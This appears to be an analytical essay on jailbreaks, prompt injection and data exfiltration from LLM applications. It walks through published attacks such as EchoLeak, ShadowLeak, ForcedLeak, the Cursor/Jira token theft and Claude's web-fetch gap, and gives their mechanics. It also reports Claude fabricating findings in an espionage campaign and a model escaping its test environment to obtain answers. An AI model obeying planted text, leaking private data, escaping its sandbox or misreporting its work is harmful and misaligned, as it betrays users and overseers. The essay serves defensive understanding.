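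The result most relevant to jailbreaks is that the share of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7% on a set of difficult conversations about sensitive subjects, which OpenAI chose to resemble real use of ChatGPT. The model did not become less helpful overall, which matters because a model can look safer just by refusing more. When Guo and colleagues left out the training examples that discourage needless refusals, the safety score rose slightly, from 95.7% to 97.4%, but helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

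For this test, however, Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy in the system message. A harmful request then conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, which is the situation the training had covered. They give this as their explanation for the improvement. Under the formal rule, the policy supplied the constraint that is missing when a user asks a model with no system prompt for a poison recipe. The conversations were also not a collection of deliberate jailbreaks, so the 0.7% is not a jailbreak success rate.

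The result is still useful to providers, who can turn part of the jailbreak problem into a problem of conflicting instructions by writing their rules into the system message. Hierarchy training then helps the model follow those rules. But this does not show that the two problems were the same beforehand, and it leaves part of the jailbreak problem in place. If a policy forbids help with chemical weapons, the model still has to decide whether a particular chemistry question falls under it. An attacker who disguises the question as homework is trying to influence that decision, however well the model ranks its instructions.

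OpenAI's names for its tests can obscure the difference. In Tutor Jailbreak, one of the 16 tests, a student tries to get an answer out of a maths tutor whose instructions forbid giving it. No safety training forbids solving an equation, so the student's attempt is a direct prompt injection in the terms used here.

A single defense seems unlikely to work even for prompt injections alone. Yu and colleagues tried to reduce attacks by editing models' hidden states as they ran. On a simulated workplace chat, an edit based on the general difference between instructions and data left the attack success rate close to its original 34.6%. An edit based on earlier attacks in the same setting reduced it to 21.2%. Another edit cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4% but barely changed it for attacks through the workplace chat or the agent's stored memories. The study tested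 small models and one method of intervention, so training might well generalize better.

### Two imagined models

Two imagined models illustrate the case for treating jailbreaks and prompt injections as separate problems. Model S (for "source") always identifies who wrote each piece of text and ranks its instructions correctly, but it is bad at recognizing harmful requests. Model H (for "harm") never helps with anything that is harmful in itself, but it cannot tell who wrote each piece of text.

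| Attack | Model S | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| A user disguises a request for a poison recipe as laboratory work | Complies | Refuses |
| A user forges a message from the provider that suspends the safety rules, then asks for the recipe | Ignores the forgery, but may supply the recipe anyway | Refuses |
| A customer asks the garden shop's chatbot for a history essay | Declines | Writes it |
| A marketing email tells the mail assistant to leave a message out of the summary | Ignores the email | Leaves the message out |
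| A web page tells an agent to write malware | Ignores the page | Refuses |

Model S is still vulnerable to jailbreaks, and Model H is still vulnerable to most injections. Either model's ability is enough to stop the web page attack, because the attack works only if the agent both accepts an instruction from a stranger and does something harmful. A planted jailbreak can therefore fail for two unrelated reasons, so a test that uses only such attacks cannot show which ability a model has.

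A supporter of the one-problem argument could object that Model H is impossible. Suppose an email tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. This is harmless if the user asked for it, perhaps while changing jobs, but it is theft if a stranger did. A model that judged harm perfectly would therefore also have to track the source of each request.

The objection is right about cases like this one, and identifying the source of text can matter for jailbreaks too. If a hospital's system prompt states that the users are nurses, a question about overdoses is less suspicious, but the model has to determine whether the hospital or the user wrote that statement. The two abilities are therefore connected. But the objection doesn't account for Model S, which identifies sources perfectly and still gives out the poison recipe. It also doesn't cover injections that do little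 harm, such as one that moves a sale to the top of a summary. A model could correctly assess the consequences as trivial and follow the injected instruction.

The thought experiment shows that a solution to one problem need not solve the other, but the two failures might still share a cause in real models, such as a tendency to respond to the style of a text. Wei and colleagues found that safety training often failed when a harmful request came in an unfamiliar form, and Ye and colleagues found that models identify speakers by how they sound. In both cases, a model learned a cue that usually accompanies the property that matters, and an attacker wrote text in which the cue was misleading. This weaker version of the argument that the two are one problem is plausible, but it also applies to many other failures in machine learning. It does not imply that teaching a model to recognize speakers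 would also teach it to recognize harm.

### Studies that measured both in the same models

If both attacks exploited the same weakness, models especially vulnerable to jailbreaks should usually be especially vulnerable to injections too. Few researchers have compared the two directly. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested both attacks on small open models without added defences. Five models gave usable results in both tests. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

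| Model | Failures on 94 injection prompts | Failures on 73 jailbreak prompts | Jailbreak prompts that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67 | 8 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 | 49 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 32 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29 | 7 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 36 | 20 |

The models' rankings on injection prompts and on jailbreaks are almost unrelated. Qwen3 1.7B did worst on the injection prompts but fairly well on the jailbreaks, while Llama 3.2 3B resisted every injection prompt but failed on about half the jailbreaks. Taken at face value, this is evidence that jailbreaks and prompt injections are separate problems.

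The evidence is weak, though. It covers only five models, and many runs timed out. The injection prompts also included role-playing jailbreaks, and in both tests the researchers counted a failure when the model gave an answer that broke its safety policies. By the definitions used here, both tests therefore mostly measured jailbreaks. The differences between their results may come from the length and style of the prompts, since the jailbreak set contained many long, complicated prompts.

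The evidence on the leading models comes from separate tests of jailbreaks and prompt injections. Timm and colleagues, whose leaderboard measures only jailbreaks, looked for universal ones, which they defined as working more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, a random search through 1,000 combinations of known techniques found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In the prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, an earlier Gemini model did worst and an earlier Claude model did best.

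Those two companies rank in the same order in both tests, as would be expected if jailbreaks and prompt injections were one problem. But the tests used different versions of the models, and a company that spends heavily on protection against jailbreaks probably does the same for injections. Timm and colleagues also tested the models with the companies' safeguards in place, so their results partly reflect the filters around a model rather than what the model has learned.

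## What data exfiltration is, and whether it needs an injection or a jailbreak

Data exfiltration is the transfer of private data to a recipient who is not entitled to it. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are ways of making a model misbehave, and exfiltration is one possible result. An attacker can cause it with a jailbreak, an injection, both or neither.

OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source security, quotes NIST's definition of exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", which doesn't specify a method. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* (2026), a collection of blog entries, defines exfiltration attacks more narrowly, as prompt injections against chatbots that have access to private information. That definition fits the incidents he collects, but it makes injection necessary by definition and so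 excludes cases where a user gets private data from a model just by asking. Damianakis and Psounis treat exfiltration as an attacker's goal and classify injections separately by how their text is constructed, since an attacker can use the same technique to steal a file or to distort a summary.

### The three parts

Suppose the shop's email makes the mail assistant search the mailbox for bank statements, but the assistant shows the results only to the user. The injection has worked, but no private data has reached the shop. If the email instead makes the assistant send the shop a public train timetable, the assistant sends data, but none of it is private. If the user asks the assistant to forward a medical letter to their doctor, the letter is private, but the doctor is entitled to it.

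Whether the recipient is entitled to the information is usually the hardest part to judge, because it depends on who the recipient is and the purpose of sharing it. For example, a colleague may see whether the user is free on Friday, but not what the user is doing on Saturday.

Accidental disclosure can involve all three parts as well. If the user asks the assistant to send the colleague an agenda and it attaches a list of salaries, private data has reached someone who shouldn't have it, but nobody was trying to get it. NIST's wording could cover this mistake, while MITRE's *Exfiltration* describes something an adversary is trying to do. Separating accidental disclosure from deliberate exfiltration is useful when investigating an incident, because an accident has no attacker to find, though the difference may not matter to the people on the salary list.

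A correct guess is not exfiltration either. If everyone at a company has an address of the form firstname.lastname, a model can work out an employee's address without having seen it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that a model asked to continue a sentence leading up to an email address nearly always writes something in the right format, whether or not the address exists. Researchers therefore have to check outputs against real data before they count a leak.

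The line between guessing and exfiltration is less clear when an attacker learns something from the model without receiving a copy of any record. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* includes attacks that determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a model on its patients' files, confirming that someone's file was in the training data would reveal that they were a patient.

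### Where the private data is

| Location | Example | How it gets into an output |
|---|---|---|
| The context | The three unread emails | The model copies text it has already received |
| Connected stores | The rest of the mailbox, the calendar, saved memories | The model or the application fetches the data first |
| The system prompt | A developer's confidential rules, or a password left among them | The model repeats its instructions |
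| The model's training data | An email address from a web page | The model reproduces text it has memorized |

The data stores connected to an assistant usually hold far more than its context does, so an attacker often wants the assistant to search them before it sends anything. These stores can include what the assistant remembers from earlier conversations. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer to an outside website. Anthropic has since fixed that vulnerability. MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* also lists information from other users of the same model as data at risk.

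The system prompt is part of the context, but the attacker who extracts it is typically the user. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security, calls this "prompt leaking". It is exfiltration only if the prompt contains something private.

Memorized training data is stored in the model's weights, so every application that uses the model carries the same data. A developer can disconnect a mailbox or take a password out of a system prompt, but can't delete one person's address from a rented model.

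### Neither attack

An assistant with excessive permissions can give away data without any attack on the model. MITRE's *Data from AI Services* notes that companies may connect agents to data sources that users cannot reach directly. Suppose a company connects its assistant to the personnel database, and an employee asks what their manager earns. The employee has not overridden any instruction, and safety training gives the model no obvious reason to refuse a question about the company's own records. The fault is that the assistant can retrieve records for an employee who is not allowed to see them.

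A model can reveal memorized data without an injection or a jailbreak. *On the Privacy of LLMs* reports sending GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 prompts that each contained only the empty header of an email. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, which were in the model's training data. The prompts gave the model no instructions to override and did not try to get past a refusal.

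Chat models can also leak memorized private data. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked three chat models for the addresses of 200 Enron employees. They left out addresses that followed an obvious pattern, since a model could guess those. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three, gave 31 of the 200 correctly in at least one of ten tries.

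The researchers then trained the models on 1,052 factual questions that had nothing to do with email and contained no personal data. DeepSeek now gave 74 of the 200 addresses. It refused about 9% of the questions both before and after, so the training seems to have improved its recall without weakening its refusals. To check whether the addresses were invented, Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked about 100 fictional employees with made-up addresses, and none of those addresses appeared in the answers.

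The results varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B, the smallest, at first refused 86% of the questions and gave only one correct address, but it gave ten after the training. Three models and one collection of emails are not enough to tell how common the effect is. The Enron emails are a stand-in for data that researchers could not ethically use. They are private only in a weak sense, because US regulators published them years ago, though without the consent of the people in them.

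An agent can also steal data when nobody has asked it to. Schneier (2026), in *Essays Tagged "Lawfare"*, mentions a model that escaped its test environment and broke into another company to get the answers to its task.

### Injection alone

In January 2026 Willison wrote about an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant followed instructions planted in one of the messages and submitted the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to the attacker's online form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the problem.

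The attack needed no jailbreak, because reading mail and submitting text to a website are ordinary tasks that a user might request.

ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, worked similarly. An outsider could submit instructions through a company's public contact form, and Agentforce would read them when an employee later asked about the entry. The instructions were to retrieve the email addresses of the company's sales contacts, which the employee could have requested too. The researchers who found the flaw used it to send the addresses to a server they controlled.

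*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) distinguishes "alignment bypass", which defeats the model's refusals or the constraints in its system prompt, from "capability abuse", which gets an agent to use permissions it already has and requires no refusal bypass. McHugh puts EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, mainly under capability abuse, since Copilot already had access to the data it leaked. This matches the NCSC's description of a confused deputy.

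Whether an injection is enough by itself depends on what the model has learned to refuse. If a provider trained a model to refuse any instruction to send passwords to an unfamiliar website, an attacker who wanted them would also need a jailbreak. Training is less likely to stop a model from sending a list of sales contacts, because people have many good reasons to send one.

### Jailbreak alone: data from the model itself

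*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) was the first well-known demonstration that ChatGPT could reproduce private details from its training data. ChatGPT looked safe at first because, when the researchers gave it random snippets to continue, only 0.02% of its output matched long passages in a large collection of web text. The figure was at least 0.85% for a presumably similar OpenAI model that was not built for chat.

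The researchers then found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat certain words endlessly, eventually stopped and wrote unrelated text. Most of this was nonsense, but some came word for word from the training data. For $200, they collected more than 10,000 different memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information such as phone numbers and addresses, 16.9% contained some that also appeared in their web collection.

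Their method probably undercounted memorized text. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found that 150 were copied, while the automatic comparison had found only 70. ChatGPT completed a passage it had already reproduced only 3.5% of the time when given the beginning. A developer who tested only for such completions could have wrongly concluded that the model had memorized very little.

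Calling this attack a jailbreak stretches the word slightly. It defeated the alignment training that normally kept ChatGPT from reciting its training data, but the prompt did not disguise a harmful request, and ChatGPT had no clear reason to refuse. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, describe two attacks that undo a model's alignment in this way, and add that ordinary users can come across memorized data without trying.

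Later work shows more clearly when a jailbreak is necessary. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, asked four commercial models to continue published books from their opening words. If a model refused, they sent random variations of the instruction until one worked. Once a model continued the text correctly, they kept asking for more. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

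| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table is not a ranking of the models. Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. A bestselling novel also isn't private data, and a model has probably memorized it much better than one person's phone number, because copies and quotations are all over the web. The experiment does show that the same request for memorized text can require a jailbreak on one model but not on another. An attacker can only extract text that the model has memorized, and how hard that is depends on the model's safeguards.

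### Jailbreak alone: stealing from others

A jailbroken model can also help its user steal data from someone else. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

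Claude's safety training should have prevented this. The operators got round it with role-play, claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one type of database theft, it spent two to six hours logging in with stolen credentials, downloading records and sorting them by value to a spy. A human then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

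Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The operators were Claude's users and gave it their own instructions, so there was no prompt injection in the sense used here. They used Claude to steal records from victims who may not have used language models at all. Unlike the data in the other cases, these records had not been entrusted to Claude, and they did not leak out through a reply to an outsider. The victims could not have protected themselves by restricting an assistant of their own. On the AI side, only Anthropic could have stopped the attack, by making Claude harder to deceive or by noticing the accounts sooner.

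### Both together

In August 2025 Willison described an attack by Zenity Labs, a security company, on the programming tool Cursor. Many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work, so an attacker could plant instructions in a ticket by emailing support. When a developer asked Cursor to look at the ticket, it sometimes searched the company's code for secret access tokens and sent one to the attacker's website.

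The planted text was an injection, because it took over a task the developer had set. It also contained a jailbreak. Models such as Claude often refuse a plain instruction to steal access tokens, so the attackers gave the tokens an invented, harmless-sounding name and described only what they looked like.

### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a list of the steps in a cyberattack, which defenders use to find places to interrupt it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, propose one for attacks on language model applications. They call the attacker's text "promptware", because they think it now behaves like malware and "prompt injection" describes only how it gets in. In their chain, the attacker gets in through injection, gains more power over the model through jailbreaking, and then pursues a goal such as data exfiltration.

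Their examples include an email worm that researchers demonstrated in 2024. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) explain it in a shorter article, also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*.

| Stage | What happens | In the email worm |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | The text arrives in an email |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak removes the model's restrictions | The text uses role-play |
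| Reconnaissance | The model looks for useful data and tools | Not demonstrated |
| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | The email stays in the mailbox, where the assistant can read it again |
| Command and control | The model fetches new orders from the attacker | Not demonstrated |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users or systems | The assistant copies the text into new emails |
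| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted | The new emails also contain the user's private data |

Brodt and colleagues applied these stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The number that passed through at least four stages is 21 in their abstract, 15 in their introduction and 22 when their table of results is added up.

| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
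|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| All | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

The 15 covers only the last period. The 21 may come from a small inconsistency, since the text mentions two five-stage attacks in 2024 but the table lists three. Counting the stages of each case separately also gives 22.

The review by Brodt and colleagues is good evidence that attacks with many stages are possible, but it doesn't show how often criminals carry them out. It covers prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, who have a reason to show as many stages as they can. Brodt and colleagues also conclude that attacks have become steadily more elaborate, but most of the change comes from comparing later years with 2023, for which they have only three cases. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to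 71% in the last period, which is a modest increase given how few cases there are.

#### Whether thefts need the jailbreak stage

The Superhuman attack suggests that the second stage of the chain, the jailbreak, may not always be necessary. If an assistant will submit emails to a form without being jailbroken, many other thefts may not need a jailbreak either.

The review fills in the privilege escalation column for all but three of its 36 cases, but the entries describe many different things and don't necessarily indicate a jailbreak. Of the 20 cases whose outcomes include data theft, only the worm has an entry that names a jailbreak. Eight of the entries refer to overriding instructions, which a prompt injection does by definition. The entry for EchoLeak appears to describe how Copilot's retrieval system mixed the attacker's text with the user's data. Six others read only "control bypass",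 which may or may not include getting past a refusal.

This is mostly because the definitions differ. Brodt and colleagues consider an injection complete once the attacker's text is in the context, even if the model ignores it. They also define jailbreaking to include getting a model to do what the application's system prompt forbids. So when a model obeys planted text against the developer's rules, they record a jailbreak as well as an injection, while Willison or Damianakis and Psounis would see only an injection.

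They also answer this objection in advance, writing that attackers may skip, merge or reorder stages, and that initial access may be enough if the planted text asks for something the model would do anyway. This concedes the point about Superhuman, but it fits badly with other parts of their account. They call a successful jailbreak the key to the stages that follow, and Schneier and colleagues describe reconnaissance as happening after the jailbreak has succeeded.

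Counting the second stage only where the table lists a jailbreak would reduce the number of cases with four or more stages from 22 to 9. That is probably too strict, since it would exclude the disguised request in the Jira ticket. McHugh's approach is better because it records alignment bypass and capability abuse separately, which would show which thefts a refusal could have stopped.

Better resistance to jailbreaks would probably not have protected the mail of Superhuman's users, because the assistant had no reason to refuse. A company that assumes a theft always proceeds from injection to jailbreak to exfiltration might miss this and expect the model's safety training to stop the theft at the jailbreak stage.

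## How data leaves through a model's outputs

A language model only emits text. For data to leave an application, the model has to read something private and emit text that contains it, and another part of the application has to carry that text outside. Suppose the shop's email gets the mail assistant to look up a bank statement and address it to the shop. The statement is still inside the application when the model finishes writing its tool call, and leaves only when the mail program runs the call and sends the message. If the program required the user's approval first and the user refused, the model could emit the same text without any data leaving.

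The software that sends the data often has another main purpose. For example, a chat window that displays pictures requests each one from the web address in the model's reply. If the model put private text in that address, the owner of the server can read it in the request. Data can leak this way even if the developer never gave the assistant a tool for sending anything.

### The lethal trifecta

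In June 2025 Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three conditions that are dangerous in combination:

- **Private data:** the agent can read it.
- **Untrusted content:** text or images that an attacker controls can reach the model.
- **External communication:** the agent can contact the outside world in a way that could carry data.

He wrote that an attacker can easily trick an agent that meets all three conditions into handing over the data. He listed 14 products where he had seen this problem since April 2023, among them ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q, and three more from the weeks before his post. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But he warned that vendors can't protect users who combine tools from different sources themselves, because the combination may meet all three even if no single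 tool does.

Removing the conditions from the mail assistant one at a time shows how far each is necessary.

**Without private data**, the shop has nothing to steal. If the user connects the assistant to an account that receives only newsletters, a planted instruction could still make the assistant send spam, but there would be no bank statements to leak. Private data is hard to remove completely, because the user's conversation with the assistant can also be private, as can anything the assistant remembers from earlier conversations.

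**Without untrusted content**, the shop can't reach the model. An assistant that reads only the user's own notes will never see the shop's email. Data could still leak by accident, but the kind of theft Willison had in mind, by planted text, requires untrusted content. A mail assistant can hardly avoid such content, since anyone can write to the user. After researchers showed that a support ticket could make the programming tool Cursor leak access tokens, Cursor advised users to connect it only to sources of trusted content. Willison thinks this is difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model.

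Without external communication, the shop's email might distort the summary, but the shop would learn nothing from it. Willison thinks this condition is generally the easiest to remove. But taking away the tool for sending mail is not enough if the assistant's replies can still contain working links or images.

The three conditions together do not guarantee a theft. The model must also follow the planted text, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra usually don't. The application must also let the model use the outgoing route while it has the private data, and the route must be able to carry that data. The word "easily" therefore overstates the danger for the most resistant models. Willison would presumably reply that a small chance is enough, since he has written that a determined attacker will find the 1% of attacks that get through. That is a good reason to treat the trifecta as a warning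 to application designers, though the trifecta doesn't predict how often thefts will occur.

### The output channels

Each of the following channels exists because of a feature that users want.

| Channel | Ordinary purpose | What has to happen for data to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reply | Answering the user | Someone not entitled to the data reads the reply |
| Images and other content that loads by itself | Showing charts, logos and previews | The interface displays the reply |
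| Links | Letting the user check a source | The user clicks |
| Browsing tool | Looking up current information | The tool opens an address |
| Messages, posts and code changes | Doing the user's work | The application runs the tool |
| Stored memory | Remembering the user's preferences | A later session uses one of the other channels |

A visible reply doesn't leak data if only the user can read it and the user is entitled to the data. In 2022, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot replied in public, so when people got it to reveal its instructions, everyone could read them. A vendor can't stop the model from replying without abolishing the product, so it can only limit who may ask and what the model can look up.

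Images can leak data without any action from the user beyond reading the answer. Browsers can limit the risk with a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load content, but this protection fails if an outsider can use one of the listed sites. The list for Superhuman's email assistant included a Google domain that also hosts online forms, so a request for an image could fill in an attacker's form. The list for Salesforce's Agentforce still included a domain whose registration had expired, and the researchers who found the flaw registered the domain themselves. According to Willison, Salesforce corrected the list and then added a mechanism to prevent its agent from generating links to untrusted domains.

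A user can stop data from leaving through a link by not clicking it, but may not know that the link contains the data. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a researcher found in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon addressed a similar risk in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links, which is safer but makes sources less convenient to open.

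A model with a browsing tool can send data out in a web request from the provider's computers instead of the user's. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can read a user's Gmail account and browse the web. Hidden instructions in an email made it search the inbox and open a web address that belonged to the attacker and contained the results. The user's browser and an employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing, because the request didn't come from the user's computer. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

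The most obvious way for data to leave is through an agent that can send messages or change code. The email worm that researchers demonstrated in 2024 put private data into new messages. Code changes can also leak data, because anyone can see a proposed change to a public project. Willison pointed out that GitHub's official connector for AI agents met all three of his conditions by itself, since it could read public reports from strangers, read private code and propose changes. A vendor can't simply block this channel, because users want the tool to send things. A rule like the mail assistant's, to ask before sending anything, keeps the feature but relies on the user to notice a bad message.

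Memory is on the list because it can spread an attack over time, although saving a note sends nothing out of the application. If planted text gets into an assistant's memory, the assistant may act on it weeks later, when the user has forgotten the page it came from. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that research teams published within ten days in July 2026. Memory can also hold the private data that an attacker steals, as it did in the attack on Claude's web-fetching tool described below. Anthropic responded by closing the outgoing route and left the memory feature in place.

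### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented example of the whole sequence. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported the flaw privately to Microsoft.

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, internal sites and chats and putting whatever seems relevant in the model's context. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but an email they send to an employee could end up in that context next to internal documents.

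#### What the user had to do

The researchers called EchoLeak a "zero-click" vulnerability because the user didn't have to open the email or click on anything. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began when the user asked Copilot about a subject that the email mentioned, such as taking leave, because Copilot didn't retrieve the email until then. This was not much of an obstacle, since an attacker could choose subjects that employees commonly ask about.

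Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The user's program requested the image automatically, and the request carried the data to the attacker's server. The user would have seen what looked like a broken image. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot had no tool for sending email, so a developer who looked only at its tools might have thought it couldn't communicate with outsiders.

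Microsoft had defences against each of these steps, and all of them failed. A classifier meant to detect injections misclassified the email as ordinary business text. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The content security policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside pages on request, and the data got out through that service. As with Superhuman and Salesforce, the last defence failed because of a site on the approved list.

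#### What was at risk

Aim Labs says the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, documents that Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organization (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Copilot can read only what the employee can read, and it fetches only part of that for any one question, so the attacker would not have received all of a company's files at once. But the employee's question might bring in confidential material, and the attacker had planted instructions asking for the most sensitive part of it.

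Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is much the same idea as the NCSC's confused deputy.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database listed it at 7.5 (high). According to both records, an attacker needed no account and no action from the user.

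#### The fix and the evidence of misuse

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on June 11, the day Aim Labs made its research public. Aim Labs knew of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack before the fix.

No one has reported any misuse. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) includes a June 14, 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none".

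Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real, but the only known attack on it was by the researchers who found the flaw. Whether it was the first also depends on the definition, because the Copilot flaw of February 2024 had already let data leave a commercial product. Ravia makes the narrower and more convincing claim that EchoLeak avoided the limits of earlier attacks, which either relied on the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or could extract only very limited data. Aim Security sold protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress how new this one was.

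### The gap in Claude's web-fetching tool

Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent leaks like ShadowLeak. Such an attack usually needs the model to compose a new web address that contains the private data. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that the user has supplied or that appeared in earlier search or fetch results. The tool's software enforces this rule, so it blocks any address the model has made up, even if an injection has fooled the model.

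*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, July 2026) describes how Ayush Paul got round a rule that stopped Claude's web tool from opening addresses Claude had composed. The tool could still open links on pages it had already fetched, so a hostile site could offer Claude a set of ready-made links and learn something from which one it opened. Claude's choices revealed personal details that it remembered from earlier conversations, even though it never composed an address.

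The rule itself had a gap because it blocked private text in an address but not information conveyed by the choice between addresses. Anthropic's documentation had listed earlier fetch results among the permitted sources of addresses. But an attacker who controls a page also controls its links, so an address's presence on a fetched page was weak evidence that it was safe. The documentation had also warned of a "residual risk" when Claude handles sensitive data together with untrusted input.

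Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it did not pay Paul a bounty. It fixed the flaw by preventing the tool from following links in pages it has fetched. This makes the tool less useful for research, which normally involves following links from one page to the next. Willison had praised the original design, and it did stop the simpler attack. But the case shows that blocking the most obvious way of using a channel does not necessarily close it.

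### Demonstrations, attempts and thefts

Researchers demonstrated all of these product flaws, and the published accounts do not identify any customer whose data was stolen. Real attacks could still have gone unnoticed, because ShadowLeak might have left no trace on the victim's computer and EchoLeak's victims would have seen only a broken image.

Attackers have used language models in confirmed data thefts, such as the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, but those thefts did not depend on text planted in an assistant's context.

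Two figures in the survey by Damianakis and Psounis provide some evidence of what people attempt outside the laboratory. Both come from scans of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and require some care to interpret.

The first figure, over 12,000 from a scan of 1.2 billion addresses, counts injections, not affected addresses. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and checked the results to exclude matches such as tutorials. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the scan. The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases would miss an injection written as ordinary business text, like the EchoLeak email.

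Few of these injections involved stealing data. The researchers added results from two search engines for internet-connected computers, which brought the total to 15,387. They then sorted the injections by aim, allowing more than one aim for each.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it output junk | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
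| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Data exfiltration | 13 |

Nine of the 13 asked for the system prompt and four for other secrets. In the Common Crawl results, about 81% of the injections were in the site operator's own content. Many of these operators seem to have wanted to stop automated systems from copying their pages, so "attacker" doesn't describe them well.

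The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarize affected pages. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models received a version that kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A likely reason is that plain text doesn't show that a sentence came from a hidden comment.

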